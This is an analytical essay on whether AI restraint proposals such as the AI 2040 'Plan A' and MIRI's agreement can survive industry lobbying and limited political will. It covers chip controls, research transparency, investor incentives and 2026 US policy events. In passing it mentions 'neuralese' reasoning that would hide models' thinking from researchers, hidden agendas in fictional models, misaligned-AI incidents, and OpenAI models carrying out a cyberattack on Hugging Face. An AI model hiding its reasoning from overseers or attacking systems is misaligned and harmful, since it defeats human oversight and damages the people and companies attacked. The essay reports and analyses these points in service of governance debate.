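According to Astral Codex Ten, US officials in the scenario act after several "Mythos moments", frightening displays of AI ability named after an Anthropic model. Analysts keep warning them that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) summarises the 2028 presidential election as being all about AI. In 2029 the president proposes joint regulation to China, which agrees. The right-hand column of the table is partly inferred.

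| Stage | What the two governments do | What changes for companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Make the deal, and stop large-scale AI research for about six months | Labs can sell existing models but not develop new ones |
| After the deal | Locate existing chips, move them to licensed data centres and control the supply of new ones | Chip makers sell only to licensed customers |
| Early 2030s | Raise a shared ceiling on AI capability step by step, with nearly all research public | Labs sell better models, but competitors can copy their methods |
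| Mid-2030s | Hold AI at about the level of the best human experts | Labs can sell models at that level but can't go beyond it |

Other countries follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. The AI Futures Project expects dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. The United States and China also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each side destroy the other's AI computing power if the deal broke down. In 2040, once researchers are confident that AI is trustworthy, governments give it the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon after.

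### An America that chooses well

Larsen, Kokotajlo and colleagues don't expect AI companies to accept restraint voluntarily. Their best guess is that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand that the race could put a tiny group in control of the world but carry on anyway, perhaps because each considers the others worse. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, predicts that the leading AI companies will oppose publishing the research, as will many parts of the US executive branch, which would have to carry out the plan.

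The supplement lists this opposition as a drawback but doesn't explain how to overcome it. The scenario avoids the problem by assuming that America acts wisely. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains on Astral Codex Ten that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries behave believably and try to thwart America when it suits them. The team therefore worked hard on why China would agree. It didn't do the same for American lobbyists, because the scenario assumes the outcome of any fight in Congress. *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks how the recommendations would become US law.

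Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could create political will in the 2030s by showing voters and politicians convincingly which policies would work. But these forecasters would arrive too late to help pass the deal. According to a reader's summary titled *Plan A by AI 2040*, companies come under pressure in 2033 to train "truthseeking" AIs. People would then be asking the regulated companies' own products how to regulate those companies, although public training records would make hidden agendas easier to find than they were in OpenBrain's models.

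The government would have strong leverage over a lab that refused to take part, because once all new chips go to licensed sites, a lab outside the system has almost nothing to train on. Officials wouldn't need the lab's consent as long as a few chip designers and factories obeyed. Alexander writes that the two governments "simply tell" these companies where to send their chips. Nvidia's success in getting export controls loosened suggests that this may be harder than it sounds.

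### What a deal does to the China argument

A verified deal would address the claim that restraint would let China win. Both governments would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and each would inspect the other's data centres. Alexander says China has an extra reason to accept, since it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position.

But a tie that helps China also means America loses its lead, which gives American companies a new version of their argument. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, concedes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that the United States would have to willingly give up "a huge chunk" of that lead. Instead of warning that restraint lets China win, a lobbyist could warn that the deal gives China American technology. That would be accurate, because the plan publishes the technology for everyone.

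Two commentators quoted by Mowshowitz doubt that any terms would suit both sides. Yishan thinks China might accept equality with America but not a deal that locks in American superiority, while Prakash expects America to insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz agrees that acceptable terms would be hard to find, but points out that many agreements looked impossible until leaders had enough reason to make them.

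Companies could also say that China would cheat. The team expects inspectors to miss up to 1.5% of China's chips. That would be up to 60,000 chips, using the rough figures given above for MIRI's agreement (40 million H100-equivalents worldwide, about 10% of them in China). Running at 40% of full speed for a year, 60,000 chips could perform about 7.6 × 10^26 operations, or three-quarters of Aguirre's training cap, and companies could use that figure effectively in television adverts. But the team calculates that a secret project with this share of China's chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason they don't want the slowdown to last much longer than that.

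The order of events also helps the companies, because the harshest restriction would come when checking was crudest. The technology for monitoring data centres closely would take one or two years to prepare, so governments would have to enforce the six-month halt of 2029 with declarations and physical inspections.

Even a perfect deal would leave opponents with other arguments. The technology writer Ramez Naam objected that the plan violates at least the spirit of the constitutional protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. He acknowledged its anti-authoritarian intent but called the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism". In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander answers that chip factories, data centres and large buyers such as Google would have to register and accept inspections, much as food producers have done for decades. This describes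 the chip rules fairly, but food producers don't have to publish their recipes. Companies could easily adopt Naam's argument, and Chinese inspectors in the United States would make it more persuasive.

### What happens to the profit motive

The deal would weaken one financial motive, the fear of falling behind competitors. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives the example of "neuralese", a way for models to reason in numbers that people can't read. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which helps researchers notice bad behaviour. Many researchers would be sorry to lose this, but each company has a reason to study neuralese in case a competitor develops it first. If all research were public, each company could see that no one else was trying. A company that did try couldn't keep its advantage, although being first to market might still be worth something.

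Labs would still have another motive to oppose the ceiling, because raising it would let them all sell better models. "AI 2040: Plan A" recognises this when it considers letting AI companies audit one another. It says each would gladly report a competitor's recklessness, but all would still be "biased against industry-wide regulation". By Mancur Olson's reasoning, dozens of companies in many countries would find it harder to organise a joint campaign than today's few leaders do, though the largest could still pay for one themselves.

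### Who gains from open research

The leading labs would lose the most, because the plan would make public their algorithms, which the team calls their "main moat" against competitors. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes the rule as letting everyone see whatever an AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. Cotra writes that this would take "strong-arming the world's most powerful companies" into giving up extremely valuable intellectual property, and expects a more limited system of outside audits instead.

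Trailing labs and newcomers would gain. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a new company could turn money directly into computing power and computing power into a frontier model, which would make frontier AI more like a commodity business. Commodity sellers usually earn thin profits, while owners of the scarce inputs, which here would be chips and data centres, do well. Technology companies would keep their data centres, and anyone could rent computing time in the ones used for research. Nvidia would have to accept inspections and sell only to licensed customers, but it could keep selling into a fast-growing market, which MIRI's limits on chip production could prevent.

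Plan A could therefore split the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent much of their computing power, would have good reason to fight it. Google would also lose its secrets, but it owns data centres and designs chips. Some people inside the labs also like the idea. Boaz Barak of OpenAI praised the push for transparency and wider access, though he was not stating the company's position.

### Whether growth would pay investors back

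Alexander thinks the plan should satisfy even people who want AI to go faster. In the scenario, yearly economic growth reaches double and even triple digits. Alexander writes that if Marc Andreessen wants a cancer cure by 2050, "we'll give it to him ...".

Whether this would compensate a lab's investors depends on how fast growth is. Suppose a lab called Harrow has sales of $40 billion a year and keeps half as profit. After it publishes its methods, competition cuts its margin to 10%, so it needs five times the sales to earn the same $20 billion. If its market share also falls to a fifth of what it was, the market has to grow 25-fold.

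| Market growth per year | Years until profits recover, same market share | Years until profits recover, a fifth of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 8.8 | 17.7 |

An investor who believes the team's growth forecast could accept the bargain, but one who expects 20% growth would wait most of a decade even if Harrow lost no customers. Mowshowitz notes that the loudest critics don't expect superintelligence soon. They see the plan's drawbacks and little of its reward, so promises of cures and explosive growth won't persuade them. Investors who expect superintelligence may still hold out for a chance of owning the winner, though that chance is worth less if, as the team believes, the race probably ends with humans losing control.

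The growth would also pay for a "citizen's dividend", starting at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035. For 340 million Americans, the first payment would total $8.5 trillion, more than a quarter of US output in 2025. AI companies and data-centre owners would be the obvious ones to tax. Because the dividend would rise with the production of computing power, Olson's unorganised public would have a large personal stake in AI policy, but it would favour making more chips. Voters might therefore support the deal but oppose a later pause.

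### What a company could call a trade secret

Plan A would keep data centres that serve customers private, as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains, but would open those used for research and training to public scrutiny. The exceptions would be a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model), some training data and some settings, and companies would lobby over which data and settings stay secret. Anyone could ask to see the rest, including computer code and the models' written reasoning.

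Suppose a lab wants to protect its methods. While the governments are still writing the rules, it asks for what AI 2040 calls filtered transparency, under which American and Chinese auditors see the research but the public gets only redacted reports. The lab can cite AI 2040's own rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak.

| Arrangement | Share of algorithms that leak |
|---|---|
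| Total research transparency | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | About 47% |
| Researchers and auditors stay inside the data centre | About 14% |

A senator worried about spies might well agree with Tarn. This would dilute the deal, though it would survive because the auditors could still enforce the ceiling. Outside scientists couldn't check the arguments that a model is safe, and Tarn would have a reason to look for secret methods again.

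Captured implementation would be harder to see. The governments adopt full transparency, but an American agency decides what stays hidden. On the advice of Tarn's engineers, the agency classes the exercises Tarn's models practise on as protected data, and the order of those exercises as protected settings. It says publishing them would help a secret foreign project. Most of what makes Tarn's models better is now hidden.

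Outsiders could still read the code, use the finished model and rent computing time to repeat the training. If their copy turned out much worse than Tarn's, they would know that the public record lacked something important, but not what it was. Chinese auditors could demand an explanation, but they might not bother if Chinese companies were using the same exemption. Tarn could also keep bad news out of the record by not looking for it. The team worries that full publication might discourage research that makes a company look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour.

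AI 2040: Plan A treats poor regulation as a bigger danger than secret projects, and recommends transparency mainly for that reason. It argues that under present conditions, officials could get up-to-date technical advice only from employees of the companies they regulate, who have "a massive conflict of interest". Public evidence would let academics and competitors check what those employees say. Of the six plans, this one most directly addresses the information problem that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described.

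But outsiders who can see a problem may not be able to stop it. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement has no real decision procedures. Under Plan A, the two governments would discuss research that worried them and perhaps agree to ban it, whereas MIRI's draft specifies who can veto what. The team hopes that courts and Congress would use the public evidence against a bad regulator. An agency that ignored the evidence would be embarrassed and might face lawsuits, but it could leave Tarn's exemption in place for years.

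An alliance between the state and the firms would probably prevent the deal. The country would then stay on what the team calls Plan D, a race to superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks the country is mostly on that path now. If a later president took the companies' side, the government could stop publishing. China and everyone else would notice quickly, and the threat to American data centres might make the president reconsider. The team admits that transparency would fail if both governments colluded to keep secrets. The governments might be tempted to do so, since companies in both countries would want the ceiling to rise.

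### What critics said

Mowshowitz lists ten common objections besides disbelief in superintelligence, none of which concerns lobbying by AI companies. The closest is that America would never do it. Mowshowitz replies "not with that attitude" and adds that anyone who believes this should work on an alternative. Kyle Corbitt found the technology roughly plausible but the politics naive, and couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country.

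Tom Davidson was concerned about "dry tinder", the chips that the world would keep accumulating while the deal held back AI capability. If the deal collapsed, those chips could fuel a much faster intelligence explosion. The team's answer includes mutually assured compute destruction, which would let governments destroy the chips before anyone could use them that way. The chips also pose a political problem. By the late 2030s, their owners would be richer than today's AI companies, and they would demand that governments lift the ceiling on capability so that the hardware they had spent years paying for could run more profitable models.

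Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, argued that the plan fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the opposite is true, and that public evidence would let anyone check the regulators' work. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, complained that readers can't easily tell what the team recommends from what it predicts. The distinction matters for industry opposition because the plan recommends, rather than predicts, that the American government will make good choices.

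Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested a way to win over people who think the danger is overblown. Both camps would agree now on events, such as unemployment above 25%, that should make everyone more open to a slowdown. The sceptics could sign because they don't expect those events to happen. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep the promise, since people have ignored many earlier red lines. Companies would also have more money at stake when an event occurred than when they signed.

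### How likely adoption is

The AI Futures Project calls the plan "plausible enough to aim for", but co-author Ryan Greenblatt says it isn't likely to happen. Kokotajlo soon changed the estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. The podcast announcement doesn't include a figure or indicate whether the estimate went up or down.

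By late September 2026, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training after a series of incidents with misaligned AI, and several industry leaders had come to favour a slower pace. But outsiders still had to rely on the companies' own judgement of the risk. Agreeing to slow down is also a smaller concession than publishing research, because a lab can speed up again but can't make a published method secret.

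Greenblatt thinks a partial or badly executed version of Plan A would still be useful, because verification and very strong transparency alone would achieve a lot. Labs would more easily accept the outside audits that Cotra expects, since the auditors could keep most of what they saw confidential. Those audits would also let labs keep the secrets that make racing worthwhile.

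## Whether a plan may take political will for granted

Ryan Greenblatt doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A, and MIRI concedes that the political will for its agreement doesn't exist. Neither admission has to count against the plans. An engineer can design a good flood barrier before the city has agreed to pay for it, even if the design doesn't cover how to win the vote. But if the developers of riverside flats are funding the councillors' election campaigns, even a good design may never be built.

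### Designs for the day leaders want to act

Scher and colleagues want a halt to be "ready to implement once the political will to do so exists" among world leaders. Aguirre asks readers to "suppose the desire to stop developing AGI and superintelligence were widespread and powerful", then explains how to stop AGI. He adds in a footnote that creating this desire would probably take either intense campaigning or "a pretty significant AI-caused disaster". Kokotajlo told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" even to an audience that probably won't listen. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes this remark with approval.

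These three defences differ. Nobody will use Scher and colleagues' draft unless leaders become willing at some point. Aguirre's supposition lets him show that stopping would be practicable, whether or not anyone wants to. Kokotajlo's argument holds even if governments never act, because people can still compare what governments do with what would be good. Scott Alexander recalls on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo thinks of Plan A as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to an outcome as good. Alexander also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready.

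There is a case for dividing the labour, too, since people who know how to count chips may be bad at winning votes.

### Feasible if someone tried

Critics often dismiss political proposals as infeasible, but Silva (2019) notes that until recently theorists had rarely examined what the word means. In an influential account, the philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood (2007) call an action feasible if a person who tried it would have a reasonable chance of succeeding. A man who refuses to phone his brother could still easily do it, so the call is feasible. By this standard, a halt to AI development is feasible if the American and Chinese governments would probably succeed if they tried, even if neither wants to.

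Ordinary usage of "feasible" is stricter. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* points out that people often call something infeasible because the money or political will is missing, even though it remains possible in some sense. Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith (2012) accommodate both views by distinguishing hard constraints, such as the laws of physics, which rule an outcome out, from soft ones, such as institutions and culture, which only make it less likely and which people can change. Industry opposition is a soft constraint. But Gilabert and Lawford-Smith also ask whether people can reach an outcome from where they are now, and whether it would be stable once they got there. A conditional plan leaves the first question unanswered but still needs an answer to the second.

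The comparison with the phone call also fails because a government is made up of many people. A president might try hard to halt AI development but be defeated in the Senate, or win there and then give the job to an agency that doesn't try. The condition "if the government tried" is met only if all these people keep trying for years, and that is most of what government independence means.

### Policy windows

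The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the best-known account of why it helps to have a proposal ready. It draws on 247 interviews about American health and transport policy. Kingdon describes three streams that mostly run separately: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists refine, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. Occasionally a crisis or a new administration brings the three together and opens a window for change. These windows close quickly, so officials usually take a proposal that already exists.

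That supports the conditional defence, but two other parts of Kingdon's account don't. Specialists drop ideas they expect politicians or the public to reject, so a proposal has to allow for opposition before the window opens. He also found that interest groups spend much of their effort blocking proposals.

AI companies can also prepare drafts in advance. Anthropic's draft federal bill was circulating in Congress before most members had any reason to think about frontier AI, and the industry has been pressing for preemption since 2025. If a disaster made Congress want to act within a month, MIRI's treaty would compete with bills the companies had already discussed with the relevant committees.

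### Why the industry affects the level of will

The conditional defence treats political will as an outside factor, but AI companies influence how worried officials are. The policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence. Leading the Future set out to make support for AI rules risky for a legislator's career. Defence officials who rely on a company's models have a reason to doubt bad news about that company.

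The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* argues that the technology industry's billionaires "can now easily overwhelm our political system". That overstates their power, since three states have passed AI safety laws and Congress has repeatedly refused to override them. But even weaker industry influence could be a problem for a plan that waits for political will. If that influence means that only a much larger disaster would move leaders to act, the plan may come into use too late. Such a plan should include some reason to think the industry wouldn't prevent the will from forming.

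Plans that assume political will most often cite a disaster as the reason it would appear. A disaster would make the companies' assurances less credible, but it could also make the government more dependent on the companies. After a wave of AI cyberattacks, officials would probably ask the leading labs to help repair the damage, and would be reluctant to shut down the labs' models while they needed that help.

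In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments build up their capacity to deal with AI now while avoiding overregulation in the short term. Officials with their own engineers and information would depend less on companies in a crisis, and companies have little reason to oppose a budget for hiring engineers. But the industry may be richer and harder to overrule by the time anyone uses that capacity.

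### The swaps rule after 2008

Industry opposition continues even after a crisis leads to a law. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, after the 2008 financial crash. One section, the swaps push-out rule, required banks with government-insured deposits to move some of their riskier derivatives trading into separate companies that taxpayers wouldn't rescue.

In May 2013, the *New York Times* reported on a House bill to undo most of this section. Recommendations from the bank Citigroup appeared in more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines. The House passed the bill that October, but the Senate didn't take it up. In December 2014, supporters added the same change to a $1.1 trillion spending bill that Congress needed to pass to keep the government open. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, phoned lawmakers to ask for their votes, and President Obama signed the bill. Regulators had let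 banks delay compliance until July 2015, so Congress removed most of the rule before it fully applied.

Lobbying wasn't the only reason. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had objected in 2010 that the section could make the financial system less safe. Most of Dodd-Frank also survived, including a new consumer protection agency that many banks disliked. But the case shows that once the public had stopped paying attention, the industry needed only a technical provision, a deadline and patience. An American compute cap passed after an AI disaster would have the same weakness, because a single paragraph in a budget bill could raise it four years later.

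### Carlsmith on the obstacles to restraint

In a March 2026 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the obstacles to "capability restraint", meaning efforts to slow or steer AI development so that safety research can keep up. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but expresses only his own views, supports such restraint and calls widespread political will its "first and most central bottleneck".

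Most of the essay is about the difficulties that would remain even if leaders were willing, especially those between rival states. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could control computing power well enough to prevent catastrophic AI for at least a few years, but doubts that it could control improvements in algorithms. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% would catch up in about four and a half.

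Deciding when to resume development is another difficulty. Inside one country, a neutral regulator can read a company's secrets and approve its next model, but an international body would need staff from rival states, who might pass those secrets home. Carlsmith also worries that restraint could concentrate power in a single project or cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states.

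Carlsmith gives industry opposition much less space. He mentions commercial pressure alongside psychological and geopolitical pressure, and lists avoiding regulatory capture among the things a domestic regulator would have to work out. He is "reasonably optimistic" that governments can make such a regulator work, and expects that a ban on dangerous research would deter most people if a government enforced it sincerely and seriously. That is plausible, but the industry's opponents are still trying to get a government that would do so. Carlsmith also remains fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation in absolute terms, despite his relative optimism.

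He argues that today's shortage of political will could change dramatically as evidence of danger builds up and AI affects more people's lives. He cites the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people, as a sign of what societies can do. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks restraint is impossible because nobody wants it today, but it doesn't address companies that influence how officials read the evidence.

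### How fear of China and doubt about the risk work together

Carlsmith also argues that the race with China may be easier to stop than people assume. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival holds back, your country may be better off holding back too.

Whether holding back is better depends on how bad a world led by the rival would be. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a world led by one's own country is worth 1, holding back is better with Carlsmith's figures as long as a world led by the rival is worth more than 0.11. This assumes that if neither country rushes, the outcome is worth the average of a world led by each. The other rows of the table keep the same five-to-one ratio between the risks but assume a less worried official.

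| Risk of extinction if your country rushes | Risk if neither rushes | Holding back is better if a rival-led world is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.67 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.92 |

An official who puts the risk at 5% would support restraint only if they thought a Chinese-led world nearly as good as an American-led one, and few people in Washington think that. Doubt about the risk can therefore defeat restraint even without lobbying. Companies that do lobby achieve more by convincing officials that the risk is 5% instead of 50% than by complaining about lost profits.

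Others also see officials' beliefs as the main obstacle. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the beliefs of about 100 to 1,000 people will determine how much political will there is, and that most decision-makers feel no urgency. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin argues that national self-interest, the difficulty of verification and AI's benefits make the political economy unfavourable to lasting restraint. People who rely on AI at work or for medical advice may oppose a halt without prompting from AI developers.

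Polls suggest that the American public is less of an obstacle than its leaders. In Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a survey of more than 3,000 adults conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred the fastest possible development. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 58% of adults worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far.

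Keeping safety rules is much milder than a halt, though, and respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster they support it. When Gallup asked Americans during 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone said AI. Politicians can safely ignore a view that most voters hold but few vote on, which gives lobbyists more influence. Public indifference and industry influence are therefore compatible explanations, and each makes the other matter more.

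### The response to Mythos

In 2026 the US government had its first real scare about AI, over Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Mowshowitz remarked in July that the government's response would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos through a programme called Glasswing. By November, a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 4,866 reported flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that were not marked as fixed and only 217 that were, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

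In early June, as Glasswing was expanding, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models (Lohrmann, 2026, *The Mythos Race*). The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models before release, according to Cameron (2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). But participation is voluntary, and officials gained no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

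The industry was still unhappy. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes companies that had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach and were shaken by a proposed system for vetting models. Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) cites Politico's reporting that some executives who had backed deregulation called the improvised crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. The government also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models.

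The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Trump's position from September to November

By then some of the industry's best-known people were asking for more oversight. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Dario Amodei, asked the government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The same month, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. In September Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman agreed that American competitive pressure did not excuse recklessness.

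On 14 September, Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He also called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump announced that he and the heads of leading AI companies had signed an accord. It includes internal and external reviews of the technology, Scripps News reports (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The White House released an executive order on "super intelligence" the same day, and the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’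 executive order and industry accord*, 2026). On 4 October Trump announced a task force under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen that month, he said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", without giving details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). His tone had changed a good deal in two months, but he had still accepted only reviews, talks and a task force, and no binding limit on what companies may build.

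### Whether lobbying explains the refusal

Industry lobbying alone does not explain these events well. Three of the industry's most prominent figures, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, wanted more government oversight than Trump did. He also approved the June order, which many companies disliked. His own statements suggest that he doubts the danger and fears falling behind China, and those two beliefs would be enough to explain the refusal.

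However, these three don't speak for the whole industry. Investors such as Marc Andreessen were still funding a campaign for light regulation. It is also much easier for a chief executive to call for oversight in general than to support a particular bill. Critics of the July statement pointed out that the companies could in theory stop the work themselves. The September accord, which lets companies police themselves, is roughly what a firm would want if it expected some kind of rule and hoped for a mild one.

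Outsiders can't check whether companies' requests changed the testing framework, because the White House is keeping its text secret. On the public evidence, the president's own beliefs explain the refusal to adopt binding rules at least as well as lobbying does. Industry may have had more influence on the voluntary measures adopted instead.

The events of 2026 only partly tested the conditional plans, because the leader whose political will they most need never wanted a halt. There was a slight opportunity for restraint, and it produced a modest result. In September the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These closely resemble the confidence-building measures at the start of Scher and colleagues' gradual route, but officials could easily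 have thought of them without MIRI's help.
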